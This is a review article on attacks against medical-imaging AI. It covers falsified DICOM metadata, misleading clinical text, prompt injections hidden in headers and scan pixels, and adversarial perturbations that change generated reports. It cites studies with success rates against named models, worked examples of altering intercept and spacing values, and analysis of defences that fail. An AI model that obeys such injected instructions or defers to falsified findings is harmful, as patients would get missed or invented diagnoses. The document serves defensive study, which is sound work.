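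The guidelines call for layered physical, technical and administrative protection, staff training and regular drills. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* reports that, for AI and cloud storage, they recommend encryption, checks that vendors comply with security rules, and monitoring for adversarial threats. At the 2026 meeting, the guideline authors gave more specific advice, which Keen describes in *Radiology vs. ransomware*. They said hospitals should check every CD or memory stick before loading it, change access rights whenever staff change, and insist on contracts that let them see vendors' logs. They also advised giving scanners extra storage, because many scanners delete old images when they fill up and a ransomware attack can keep the archive offline for weeks.

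Most of this advice is about keeping intruders out and the department running. It would make tampering harder, but a hospital could follow all of it and still be unable to tell whether a particular scan had been altered.

Since 2023, American law has required manufacturers applying to market new internet-capable medical devices to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws and a list of each device's software components. The FDA's guidance on these applications recommends threat modelling, security testing, and controls that include authentication, encryption and logging. It also recommends that devices verify that incoming data have not changed in transit or in storage, which addresses altered scans more directly than anything in the summaries of the ACR/SIIM guidelines. But the guidance is not binding, and it does not call for DICOM signatures.

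The Danish team argues that each vulnerable server in its study is either an uncertified product used in breach of regulations or a certified one whose owner doesn't follow the security instructions. This division seems too simple, because some of the servers may not be medical devices and others may be older products that regulators approved before the present requirements. However, the team found 85 uncertified products at sites it confirmed were medical, so some clinics may be relying on software that no regulator has reviewed.

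### The record of real incidents

Outside research, there is still no documented case of someone altering a clinical image to mislead a doctor or an AI model. Kelly and colleagues knew of none in 2023. In Keen's September 2026 report, Po-Hao Chen, lead author of the ACR/SIIM guidelines, says no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Chen also says such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but nobody can check this without published data.

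A notice beside Keen's article advertises "real-world cases" from a 2026 radiology congress in Vienna, including a prompt hidden in an abdominal CT image, but it names no hospital, date or affected patient. Researchers make images like this for experiments, so the notice is not evidence that anyone has used one against a hospital.

Most attacks that hospitals report are carried out for money or to steal data. The FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organizations in 2025, according to Keen. The lack of known tampering cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because few hospitals could detect tampering. Without a digital signature or a separate copy of the original, a hospital would probably record a misdiagnosis caused by tampering as an ordinary error.

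## False DICOM metadata

An attacker can cause a scan to be misread by changing only the metadata in its DICOM file. A false value in the header can change how software interprets the pixels, so that a 7 mm nodule measures 5 mm. A false statement in the header can mislead a VLM that reads it alongside the image and relies on the statement over the image. An attacker can also put an instruction in a text field telling a VLM what to report.

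The evidence for these attacks is uneven. Researchers have tested false statements on VLMs with real CT scans and chest X-rays. The evidence that false pixel values cause harm is mainly arithmetic. In one experiment, a heart CT model failed when the scale was wrong, but nobody had falsified a header. No published study appears to have measured the effect of an instruction in a real DICOM header. The closest experiment put instructions in database records attached to X-rays.

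A model that receives only pixels cannot act on a statement or instruction in the header, but false header values can still affect it through preprocessing.

### False values that change what the pixels mean

CT software converts each stored number x to a density h on the Hounsfield scale:

h = a · x + b

The header supplies the rescale slope and intercept, which convert stored values to Hounsfield units. *Automated computed tomography and magnetic resonance imaging segmentation using deep learning* (2023) explains that this conversion exists largely so that files can avoid negative numbers. Suppose a voxel has a stored value of 1064 and the slope is 1. With the correct intercept of −1024, its density is 1064 − 1024 = 40 Hounsfield units, typical of soft tissue. If an attacker changes the intercept to 0, its density becomes 1064 units, as dense as hard bone.

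All the other voxels shift by the same amount. Air, which should read −1000 units, has a stored value of 24, so it now reads as 24 units. In a soft-tissue window, air that should be black appears close to mid-grey, and the organs turn white. *Stochastic tissue window normalization of deep learning on computed tomography* (2019) warns that models trained with one fixed window may do worse on scans with different contrast, and this shift would be an extreme case.

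A radiologist would probably notice a large change to the intercept, because the viewer normally applies it too. A shift of 20 units would be much harder to see and could still matter where a diagnosis depends on a density threshold.

Some preprocessing cancels the attack. If software rescales each image by its own darkest and brightest values, the slope and intercept don't affect the result. The pipeline in *The Protocol Genome* (Joseph, 2025) similarly normalizes each MRI series by its own statistics, but it uses Hounsfield units for CT.

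The header also gives the pixel spacing, the real distance between neighbouring pixels. A nodule 10 pixels wide measures 7 mm at a spacing of 0.7 mm, but 5 mm at a spacing of 0.5 mm. If a hospital follows up nodules of 6 mm or more, changing the spacing from 0.7 mm to 0.5 mm would remove the patient from follow-up. The model could outline the nodule perfectly and still report the wrong size, and so could a radiologist using the viewer's measuring tool, if the tool relies on the same spacing.

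False spacing causes more serious errors in volume measurements and comparisons between scans. If the recorded distance between slices is reduced in the same proportion, the nodule's calculated volume falls to (5/7)³, or about 36%, of the true figure. If only the earlier of two scans has the false spacing, an unchanged nodule will appear to have grown from 5 mm to 7 mm.

Wrong spacing can also make a model miss its target. *Beyond Segmentation* (2026) tested a network trained on images with 0.5 mm voxels to find the openings of the two coronary arteries on heart CT. When run at other spacings on 58 test scans, the network began to fail at 0.7 mm, and at 1.5 mm it missed every opening by more than 5 mm. Networks trained and tested at the same coarse spacing did not fail, so the paper attributes the failures to the change in the apparent size of the anatomy, not to the loss of detail.

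A false header could produce the same mismatch. If a scan has 0.7 mm voxels but its header gives 0.5 mm, the software treats the scan as already the right size and doesn't resize it, so the network receives a heart at the wrong scale. However, the experiment changed the scale in all three dimensions, while a false pixel spacing alone would distort only two.

A few models take header values as input. Joseph's model reads fields such as scanner type, tube voltage and slice thickness along with the image. On data from an outside health system, it reached an AUROC of 0.901, against 0.847 for the comparison model. Joseph lists crafted headers that cause "mistaken yet confident predictions" as a threat, but did not test any.

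### When the header contradicts the image

*Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, November 2026) is the most direct test of false statements. It tested whether a VLM could act as a quality check on chest CT. Software that measures a nodule's growth needs two series covering the same part of the body. If some slices are lost in transfer, the pixel data will be incomplete, but a header summary made before the transfer may still describe the series as complete.

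Avelar started with 60 pairs of CT series from an American lung screening trial. Each pair appeared once intact and three times with a defect: slices missing from one end, a gap in the middle, or two series shifted so that they covered different ranges. That made 240 cases, 180 of them defective. The correct answer for each case could be determined exactly from the slice positions.

The models saw a single front-on slice through each series. In the "aligned" view, both series shared one scale and missing data appeared black. In the "native" view, each series had its own position labels, so a model had to work out what was missing. The models had to admit or refuse each pair after seeing one of the following:

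- the header alone, as a one-line summary
- the image alone
- the image with a correct header
- the image with a false header, which described defective pairs as complete and intact pairs as cut short.

Only four of the nine VLMs were useful when given the image alone. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Nemotron-3.5-VL and Gemma-4 missed at most 8% of the defects. Llama-3.2-11B and MedGemma-1.5 missed at least 96%, while Muse-Glimmer and Qwen3-VL rejected nearly every intact pair. Avelar gives no separate image-only result for the ninth model, Llama-3.2-90B.

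Even the useful models raised false alarms, but a correct header helped reduce them. Nemotron refused 17% of intact pairs in the aligned view without a correct header, and none with one.

Avelar then retested the defects that each model had detected from the image, adding a false header that described the pair as complete. The header came either with the image or in a second message, after the model had answered. The table shows how many of these defects the model still reported.

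| Model and view | Intact pairs refused, image only | Defects admitted: header with image | Header after answer | Header after answer, with warning | Header as a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, aligned | 55% | 2% | 91% | 1% | 52% |
| Haiku, native | 38% | 35% | 99% | 9% | 96% |
| Sonnet, aligned | 33% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 71% |
| Sonnet, native | 2% | 1% | 74% | 0% | 97% |
| Nemotron, aligned | 17% | 43% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
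| Nemotron, native | 4% | 97% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemma, aligned (15 patients) | – | 11% | 64% | – | – |

Letting a model judge the image before it saw the metadata made the results worse. When the two Claude models answered from a false header first and then saw the image, they corrected 98% to 100% of the errors the header had caused. Nemotron in the native view was an exception, as it admitted nearly all the defects whichever way the header arrived.

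A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so a second question alone does not explain the reversals. A claim that the pair was complete, with no header values, reversed at most 5% of the Claude models' refusals and 30% to 44% of Nemotron's. The numbers in the header seem to have made it persuasive. The last column matters for AI agents, which often fetch metadata with a software tool after looking at a scan. Sonnet resisted the false header fairly well when it came in a message in the aligned view, but reversed its refusal 71% of the time when a tool supplied the header.

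A model that reads images unreliably has some reason to defer to the header's exact numbers. Haiku wrongly refused 56 of 120 views of intact pairs, and it corrected all 56 after receiving a true header in the second message. But it is hard to defend reaching opposite decisions from the same image and header depending on which came first.

The one-sentence warning told the model that the header might be wrong and that it should trust the image if they disagreed. It cut reversals after the model's answer to 9% or less. But Haiku still rejected intact scans at least 95% of the time when a late header falsely described them as cut short. The warning also raised Nemotron's refusals of intact pairs with a correct header from 0% to 12%.

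Avelar also found 24 pairs in the screening data whose coverage actually differed. In the aligned view, a false header overturned 21 of Haiku's 23 correct refusals when it came late, compared with 5 of 23 when it came with the image. The synthetic defects therefore do not fully explain the effect.

The study was about stale or faulty metadata, and nobody tried to write a header that would get past the warning. The summaries were synthetic, and Avelar tested raw header fields on only one model. In the aligned view, the picture depends on the true slice positions, which come from the DICOM header. An attacker who also changed those could give the model a false picture along with the false summary.

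### Misleading clinical text

Headers can also hold clinical text, such as the reason for the examination. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (May 2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues tested how misleading text of this kind affects diagnosis. They had eight VLMs classify 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, as normal or abnormal. They then replaced each X-ray's accompanying text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

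| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image and text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Opposite text | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17–0.34 |
| Opposite image, scored against the original diagnosis | 0.82 | 0.82 | – |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.68 |

A model that ignored the X-ray and followed text that was right 83% of the time would score about 0.17 when the text was reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly that. Restrepo and colleagues report that 66% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct decisions flipped, but a fall from 0.83 to 0.17 means that at least 79% of its correct answers became wrong.

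The correct labels in the test came from written radiology reports, so the accompanying text was an unusually good guide to them. A typical DICOM header contains much less information about the diagnosis.

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested different sources of misleading text separately. It gave ten VLMs 240 chest X-rays and counted only the cases each model got right from the image alone. A false reason for the examination, the item most like header text, made the models change 45.6% of these answers on average. A false earlier report changed 60.9%, and a false preliminary note changed 78.1%. But the models chose the right finding from the image only 8% to 36% of the time, so some of the changed answers were probably lucky guesses.

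Results differ on whether a warning helps. Restrepo and colleagues told their models to prioritize the image over the text, but this made no meaningful difference. Avelar's one-sentence warning worked much better, perhaps because it told the model that the header could be wrong and how to handle a conflict. The visual task was also easier for the models given this warning. They could nearly always see that slices were missing, whereas two of Restrepo's models did no better than guessing when given only the X-ray, and telling a model to trust an image it cannot read does little good. In a pilot with GPT-5.5, Lee and colleagues found that a prompt about conflicting evidence reduced errors, which suggests that wording also matters.

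A warning that works at first may also stop working later in the conversation, and Avelar tested the warning with only one follow-up message. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had users argue with four VLMs about radiology images. In some conversations, the users supported their argument with a fabricated prescription. In 915 conversations a model rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it changed its answer in a later turn.

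### Instructions in header text

To inject a prompt through a header, an attacker would write an instruction in a text field and rely on the hospital's software to pass that field to a VLM. The attack would not require a false measurement or diagnosis.

Speakers at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology in Vienna warned about instructions hidden in DICOM headers. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026) quotes the radiologist Brendan Kelly, who called the headers "a particular vulnerability". AuntMinnieEurope says people do not see these instructions, but a model reads them as legitimate input. MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Do No Harm* (2026) adds that the instructions could spread from one system to another if an AI agent acts on them. All three articles cover the same session, so they count as one warning. None reports an experiment with headers, and the session's measured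 example used text inside the image.

The closest measurement is in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026), which tested an application that looks up similar X-rays while drafting Covid-19 reports. Kearns placed instructions in the metadata of the X-ray records that the search returned. Across 20 attacks on each of five small commercial models, 31% succeeded. Instructions in free-text clinical fields succeeded 42% of the time.

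Kearns then redesigned the application. Separate agents handled different parts of the job, each with only the data and tools it needed, and a filter screened the clinical text. Success fell to 10% through X-ray metadata and 25% through clinical fields. The improvement depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's goal | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Leak data, misuse tools or replace the report | 21.7% | 2.5% |
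| Change the diagnosis through X-ray metadata | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through clinical fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Kelly's main recommendation is to reduce an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it has just read. This would stop a header from making an agent open other patients' records. It would do much less to protect the diagnosis, because stating a diagnosis is part of the agent's job and needs no special permission.

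The filter rejected only two of the 20 attacks made through clinical fields. Both were crude commands, and it missed instructions that resembled ordinary clinical notes. It did not screen the retrieved X-ray records. Kearns ran each attack once per model and design, and did not test attackers who had adapted to the finished defences.

The experiment shows that models can follow instructions in image metadata once they receive them. The 31% figure does not measure the success rate of an attack through DICOM, because the metadata was in a database that the application already passed to its models. Many radiology products may never send free-text header fields to a VLM, so whether the attack works on a given product depends first on which fields that product sends to the model.

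### Checking the header

The simplest defence is to reject impossible values, such as a negative pixel spacing. This would catch accidental errors and careless attacks, but not the two attacks calculated above, because spacings of 0.5 mm and 0.7 mm are ordinary for a chest CT and an intercept of 0 is legitimate in files that store negative numbers directly.

Comparing the header with the pixels is more demanding for an attacker. The air around a patient should come out near −1000 Hounsfield units, but with the false intercept it comes out at 24. Checking a second material makes it hard to hide a false slope, because two points determine a straight line. If a stored value of 24 is air and 1064 is soft tissue at 40 units, then

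a = (40 + 1000) / (1064 − 24) = 1

and the intercept must be −1024. Soft tissue varies, so the check would need some tolerance, and an attacker who knew the tolerance could keep the change within it.

Pixel spacing has no such fixed reference, but it can be checked against the patient's earlier scans. A chest 500 pixels wide measures 35 cm at 0.7 mm per pixel and 25 cm at 0.5 mm per pixel, and a 10 cm difference between an adult's scans would indicate a false spacing value. This check fails if the attacker has changed the earlier files too. A digital signature would reveal the change directly if it covered the spacing field.

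Nobody seems to have tested these comparisons against an attacker. Avelar tested a simple program that compared the extent and brightness of the two CT series without using AI or reading the header. It missed 1 of 360 views of synthetic defects and none of 48 views of real ones. For a narrow question like missing slices, the program is a better safeguard than any of the VLMs, though nobody tried to evade it.

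A hospital can also limit which fields the model sees. Avelar recommends testing a VLM with contradictory metadata, given both alongside the image and after the VLM has answered, and withholding the metadata or adding a warning if the VLM fails. The model in *Meta-CLIP* (Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) learns from DICOM fields during training but needs none when it reads a new scan. Preprocessing may still need the spacing and intercept, so leaving fields out of the model's input protects against false statements and instructions but not against false pixel values.

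Withholding metadata fields can reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Radiographic Disease Detection with MetaCheX, a Context-Aware Multimodal Model* (2025) found that details such as age and sex can improve the diagnosis of chest X-rays, although the benefit varied by disease. Other models may do better without them. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, adding age, gender, race and insurance status raised the odds of a clinical failure by 11% in language models answering questions about radiology, possibly because these general-purpose models relied on stereotypes, whereas MetaCheX had learned how to use the fields.

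A compromise is to pass on only numbers and coded terms, which would help against prompt injection because they leave little room for an instruction. It would not stop a false measurement, and in Avelar's tests header values misled the Claude models much more easily than a plain claim did.

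## Instructions and false findings written into the image

Words that are part of the picture still reach a model when the header text is withheld. Many scans contain such words for good reason. An "L" or "R" on an X-ray marks the left or right side of the body, and ultrasound images often include measurements and the patient's name. A VLM that can read these can also read a false diagnosis or an instruction that an attacker has added.

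### How a model reads words in a scan

A VLM's image encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each one to numbers, which the language model processes together with the user's question. These numbers don't reliably indicate who wrote any words in the picture or whether the model should trust them. The training data includes many pictures with correct captions and labels, so the model tends to use written words as evidence. It is also trained to follow instructions, so it may treat words in a picture as a command.

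In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) wrote short false diagnoses on photographs of skin lesions and measured how three image encoders responded. In all three, the encoded image shifted toward the meaning of the added words. Text of the same size and contrast but without diagnostic content caused no detectable shift of this kind, so covering part of the picture does not explain the shift.

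The effect rose sharply once the letters were about 6 to 10 pixels high at the encoder's input, so preprocessing can determine whether an attack works. Suppose an X-ray 2,240 pixels wide has letters 50 pixels high. If software shrinks the whole image to 224 pixels wide, the letters end up 5 pixels high and probably have little effect. If it first crops the image to a region 560 pixels wide and shrinks that to 224, the letters are 20 pixels high, well above the size at which the effect rose.

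A radiologist can miss faint text because two neighbouring shades of dark grey look the same on a monitor, and because there is little reason to search the empty background of a scan. The model receives the pixel values, so a difference of a few grey levels may be enough for it to read the words. However, according to *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), blending text into its background hides it from people but can also make it harder for the model to read.

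### False reports on brain MRI

Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) report the largest radiology test in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*. OCR (optical character recognition) converts pictured text into machine-readable text. The researchers asked ten vision-language models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. They tested unaltered scans, scans with a visible false radiology report, and scans with text that human reviewers could not see. They also tested a multi-stage defensive prompt. None of the models had been validated for diagnosis.

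| Median of ten models | Accuracy | Healthy scans called tumours | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scans | 0.69 | 0.41 | – |
| Visible false report | – | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hidden text | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Hidden text, defensive prompt | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With the visible report, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain, which reduced their specificity (the share of healthy scans correctly cleared) to 0.00. But the models were already poor at this task, and the typical one reported tumours in 41% of healthy scans without the report.

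In both rows for hidden text, the attack success rate and the accuracy add up to 1, so the success rate seems to be the share of wrong answers, including mistakes the models would have made anyway. By that measure, it would be 0.31 with no attack. Hidden text raised it by 0.26, to 0.57, and the defensive prompt lowered it to 0.44, reversing half of that increase. The prompt therefore helped more than the drop alone suggests, but the typical model still reported tumours in two-thirds of healthy scans, and three models did so in all of them.

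The hidden text seems mainly to have made models invent tumours. The accuracy on unaltered scans is midway between the sensitivity (the share of tumours detected, 0.79) and the specificity (0.59), which suggests that about half of the scans showed tumours. If so, sensitivity under the hidden attack was roughly

2 × 0.43 − (1 − 0.84) = 0.70,

only a little lower than before. This is an approximation, because medians from different models need not fit together exactly. The visible report must have worked in both directions if 97% of answers were wrong, hiding real tumours as well as inventing false ones.

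Akbasli and colleagues tested ten models on 600 studies under five conditions, which should produce 30,000 answers, but they analysed 27,000. If the missing 3,000 include refusals, the models may have been somewhat safer than these figures indicate.

### The first tests in cancer imaging

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues gave an earlier demonstration in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. Nine were liver scans (CT, MRI or ultrasound), and the rest were skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides. In 594 attacks on four models from 2024, they added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy.

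Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues defined attack success as the increase in the share of cancers that a model missed. The table also includes results for liver scans alone, from an earlier version of their work, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024).

| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Attack success | Attack success, liver scans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
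| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 36% |

This definition makes a weak model look safer, because a model that already misses many cancers leaves fewer for the attack to hide. The attack's success rate was 16 percentage points lower on Reka Core than on GPT-4o, but it made both models miss about 86% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. The two Claude models missed about half.

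The researchers put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the scan, or in a separate image sent before the scan. The first two methods caused harm in almost every test, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less affected. The third worked less well, possibly because the model's safeguards were more likely to be triggered once it had written the instruction out.

Faint or tiny text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers with conspicuous text, 14% with faint text and 35% with no attack, so the faint instruction probably had no effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% with faint text, about twice its rate with no attack. Attacks succeeded more often on CT (58%) than on MRI (49%) or ultrasound (32%), but each type of scan had only three patients.

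### Believing a finding and obeying an instruction

Akbasli's false report could work if the model accepted it as true, but the instruction in the oncology study could work only if the model followed it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested could read the instruction in a test picture, but only the larger models followed it.

An embedded instruction calls for something the user did not request, so developers can try to make the model follow only the user's instructions. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) lists three ways to do this: marking untrusted material, sending instructions and data in separate fields, and training models to give some instructions priority. Even a simple prompt can help. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024), telling GPT-4V, an early VLM, to ignore instructions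 in images cut the attack success rate to 1.8%.

A false finding is not an instruction, so a rule about who may give instructions does not apply to it. It also appears to answer the user's question about what the scan shows. In Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues' *A pen mark is all you need*, three VLMs classified pathology slides with handwritten labels that gave the tumour's stage, its spread to lymph nodes or its mutation. The models' accuracy was 0% when the labels were wrong and 84% to 100% when the labels were right. Logos also misled the models, with accuracy of at most 9% when prostate cancer slides carried the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre, or vice versa.

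The researchers then told the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks. Accuracy with misleading text rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. The prompt given to GPT-4V worked better, although the models and tasks differed. The pathology models were also mediocre on unlabelled slides, which may explain why the instruction failed, as in Restrepo's X-ray tests.

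A defense against false findings must either check whether the text is true or keep it from reaching the model. For example, a hospital could accept written findings only from a verified source, or remove the text before the model reads the scan.

### Tests on newer models

In *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (April 2026), Güler, Kraus and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 52 close-up images of moles and melanomas. They added one small word to the corner of each image, "benign" on melanomas and "malign" on harmless moles. The models' accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9%. Putting the word in the file's metadata instead lowered accuracy just as much.

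The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose slightly when the false word was added, so it gave no useful warning. Their answers also became more consistent. The share of images on which they changed their answer between repeated runs fell from between 15% and 25% to at most 2%. A hospital that treated consistent answers as reliable would therefore have trusted the manipulated ones more.

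This was a worst case for the models, because the attacker knew every diagnosis and always wrote the opposite. The models were also barely better than guessing on a set that was half melanomas, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even without an attack. Radiology models may also be weak at reading images. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-5.1 did not benefit significantly from seeing the exam's images, Claude models benefited a little and Gemini 3 Pro benefited more.

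No published study appears to have tested models released in late 2026 on medical images containing false text. Avelar's November 2026 study used newer Claude models but put its false statements in header summaries. Better image reading might make models more likely to reject a false label, but it might also help them read fainter text. *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* found that attacks succeeded more often on models that were better at reading text.

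### Defensive prompts and second checks

In the oncology study, reminding the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested more elaborate defences on newer models with non-medical images. In one defence, a separate model extracted the text from the image, and the main model then received both that text and the original image.

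| Attack success rate | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Extracted text, with suspected injections left out | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Marking all the text as untrusted worked better than leaving out the suspicious parts. One likely reason is that the main model could still read the attack in the picture, and the marking identified which words to distrust. Prompts alone were less dependable. One prompt reduced the attack success rate on Gemini from 85% to 18% but left the rate on GPT-5.5 almost unchanged at 46%. These attacks were instructions, so the table may overstate how well the same defences would work against a false diagnosis.

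Another precaution is to have a second model check the first. In the oncology study, this supervisor model checked the image for malicious content before confirming or correcting the first model's answer. This failed for the same three models, perhaps because the supervisor received the same altered image.

Paul and colleagues measured this problem in a system that gave two answers about each skin lesion. One was the majority diagnosis among the five most similar images in a library, and the other came from a VLM that also saw those images. Both answers were wrong in 55% of cases when the system cropped the picture before searching the library, and in 35% when it searched with the whole picture, which made the false text smaller. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. The comparison would have flagged only 29% of the cases with at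 least one wrong answer when the system cropped the picture, and 57% when it did not. A useful second check needs unaltered evidence, such as an earlier scan or a copy of the original image.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning can also give false reassurance. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, wrote false statements on surgical videos and asked four VLMs whether the videos showed bleeding. In one test, the models had to judge the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before answering. The false text corrupted these judgements as well as the final answer. Reasoning in steps raised accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but lowered it from 50% to 37% for o4-mini-high. The researchers suggest raising an alarm when a model's observations contradict its conclusion, but this would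 miss cases in which the false text changed both.

### Removing text before the model sees it

Removing text from an image works against both false findings and instructions, because a model cannot read words that are no longer there. Software would find the text and blank it out or fill in the background before passing the image to the model. None of the studies above tested this on radiology images. The extraction defences in *Repeat-After-Me* left the words in the picture, so their results don't show how well removal would work.

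Software can't remove text that it doesn't detect. eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* reports that researchers degraded images until text-detection software could no longer find the words, but vision language models could still read them. A hospital would need a detector at least as sensitive as the model it protects, and would need to test that detector on faint text at the size and contrast the model receives.

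Removing text can also destroy information that the model needs. If software deletes the "R" from a chest X-ray, a model may be unable to distinguish a mirrored image from one of the rare patients whose heart is on the right. Rejecting every image with text would be worse, because it would block most ordinary X-rays. It would also block some pathology slides. At five German institutions in the pen-mark study, 18.1% of slides had pen marks, and about two-thirds of the marked slides included readable text.

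A more practical filter would keep only expected marks, such as "L" and "R", and remove everything else outside the body. The scan's header can also record the side, so software could compare it with the marker and send any mismatch to a person. An attacker could still swap one permitted letter for the other, or use a side marker as the trigger for a backdoor. Words written across the anatomy are harder to handle because software cannot recover the tissue underneath, so it should send those images to a person instead of filling in the missing tissue.

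Akbasli and colleagues recommend controlling where images come from and handling text carefully. The scanner's digital signature would not reveal words typed before signing, so the hospital would also need to record who annotated the image.

### Checks by people

The tumour or healthy tissue is still visible in these attacks, unlike in the CT-GAN experiment, and only the model's description of it is false. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the model's answer should therefore catch most of these errors.

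Looking for suspicious text is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues made false text look like an equipment readout, which surgeons see all the time. The false text lowered accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80% to 50% for o4-mini-high and from 100% to 58% for Qwen 2.5-VL, but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only ten clips showed bleeding, but the researchers reasonably conclude that a person watching the screen is not a sufficient safeguard.

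False text in only the first video frame also reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy across all the surgical tasks, from 65% to 44%. A CT scan is also a long series of images, so a radiologist might scroll past one altered slice that a VLM reads. The video results don't show how often such an attack would succeed on CT.

Seeing the model's answer first weakens the human check. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which researchers said that expertise could act as a safeguard but could also anchor the exchange with the model. They said training should teach readers to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The order of work matters most when an attack hides disease. If a hospital asks radiologists to review only the scans that a model flags, they will catch an invented tumour but may never open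 a scan in which a real tumour has been hidden.

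## Attacks that change the findings in a generated report

An attacker can make a model write a false report by changing the scan's pixels, without adding any words to the image. Methods that mislead classifiers, such as PGD, can produce these changes, but the changes have to alter a paragraph or more of text instead of a single label.

### How a model turns a scan into a report

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that a typical VLM has a projector between its image encoder and its language model. The projector converts the encoder's numbers to the form in which the language model handles words. The language model then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For an image I and a prompt x, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, give the probability of a report with tokens y₁ to y_M as a product:

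π(y | I, x) = π(y₁ | I, x) · π(y₂ | I, x, y₁) · … · π(y_M | I, x, y₁, …, y_(M−1))

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

Suppose a draft report has reached "In the right upper lobe there is", and the model gives "a" a probability of 55% and "no" a probability of 45%. If it always picks the more likely word, it will write "a" and go on to describe a nodule. An attacker who shifts 6 percentage points from "a" to "no" gets "no nodule" instead. Because the model bases each new word on the text so far, it will probably leave the nodule out of the conclusion too.

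An attack on a report generator must produce a false report that also gets past the radiologist who reads it, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to produce a wrong label. The language model writes fluent text without the attacker's help, but the text may contradict itself. A draft that describes a nodule in one paragraph and clear lungs in the next would make most radiologists look again. The change must also affect the patient's care. Calling a nodule "tiny" instead of "small" probably wouldn't change the treatment, but leaving out a 12 mm nodule could delay a cancer diagnosis.

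With full access to the model, an attacker can choose a false report y* and search for the perturbation δ that makes it most likely:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | I + δ, x, y*₁, …, y*₍ₜ₋₁₎)

Attacking the whole report generator requires calculations through the encoder, the projector and the language model. Attacking only the image encoder takes less computation. The attacker alters the scan to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original. The attacker can then use a public encoder as a substitute for the target's, but has less control over what the false report says. Altered images can also corrupt the search in systems that look up similar cases before writing, as in *Medusa* (2025).

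### Hiding and inventing findings in chest CT reports

In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked two models that write reports from whole chest CT scans. They altered both the scans, which came from the public dataset RadGenome, and the accompanying text prompts. The altered inputs made the models omit or invent high-risk findings, such as nodules and other lesions.

Irshad, Kim and Kim call their threat model clinically risky adversarial report generation. It covers realistic changes to a report that could cause harm, such as a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary biopsy. They believe they are the first to show that leading CT report generation models can be deceived in this way. Rafferty and colleagues had already built attacks around clinical errors, but against classifiers.

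The paper's abstract is evidence that the attack is possible, but it gives no success rates for omission or fabrication, no perturbation budget and no description of the attacker's access to the models. It therefore does not show how often the attack works or whether a radiologist would notice the changes to the scan.

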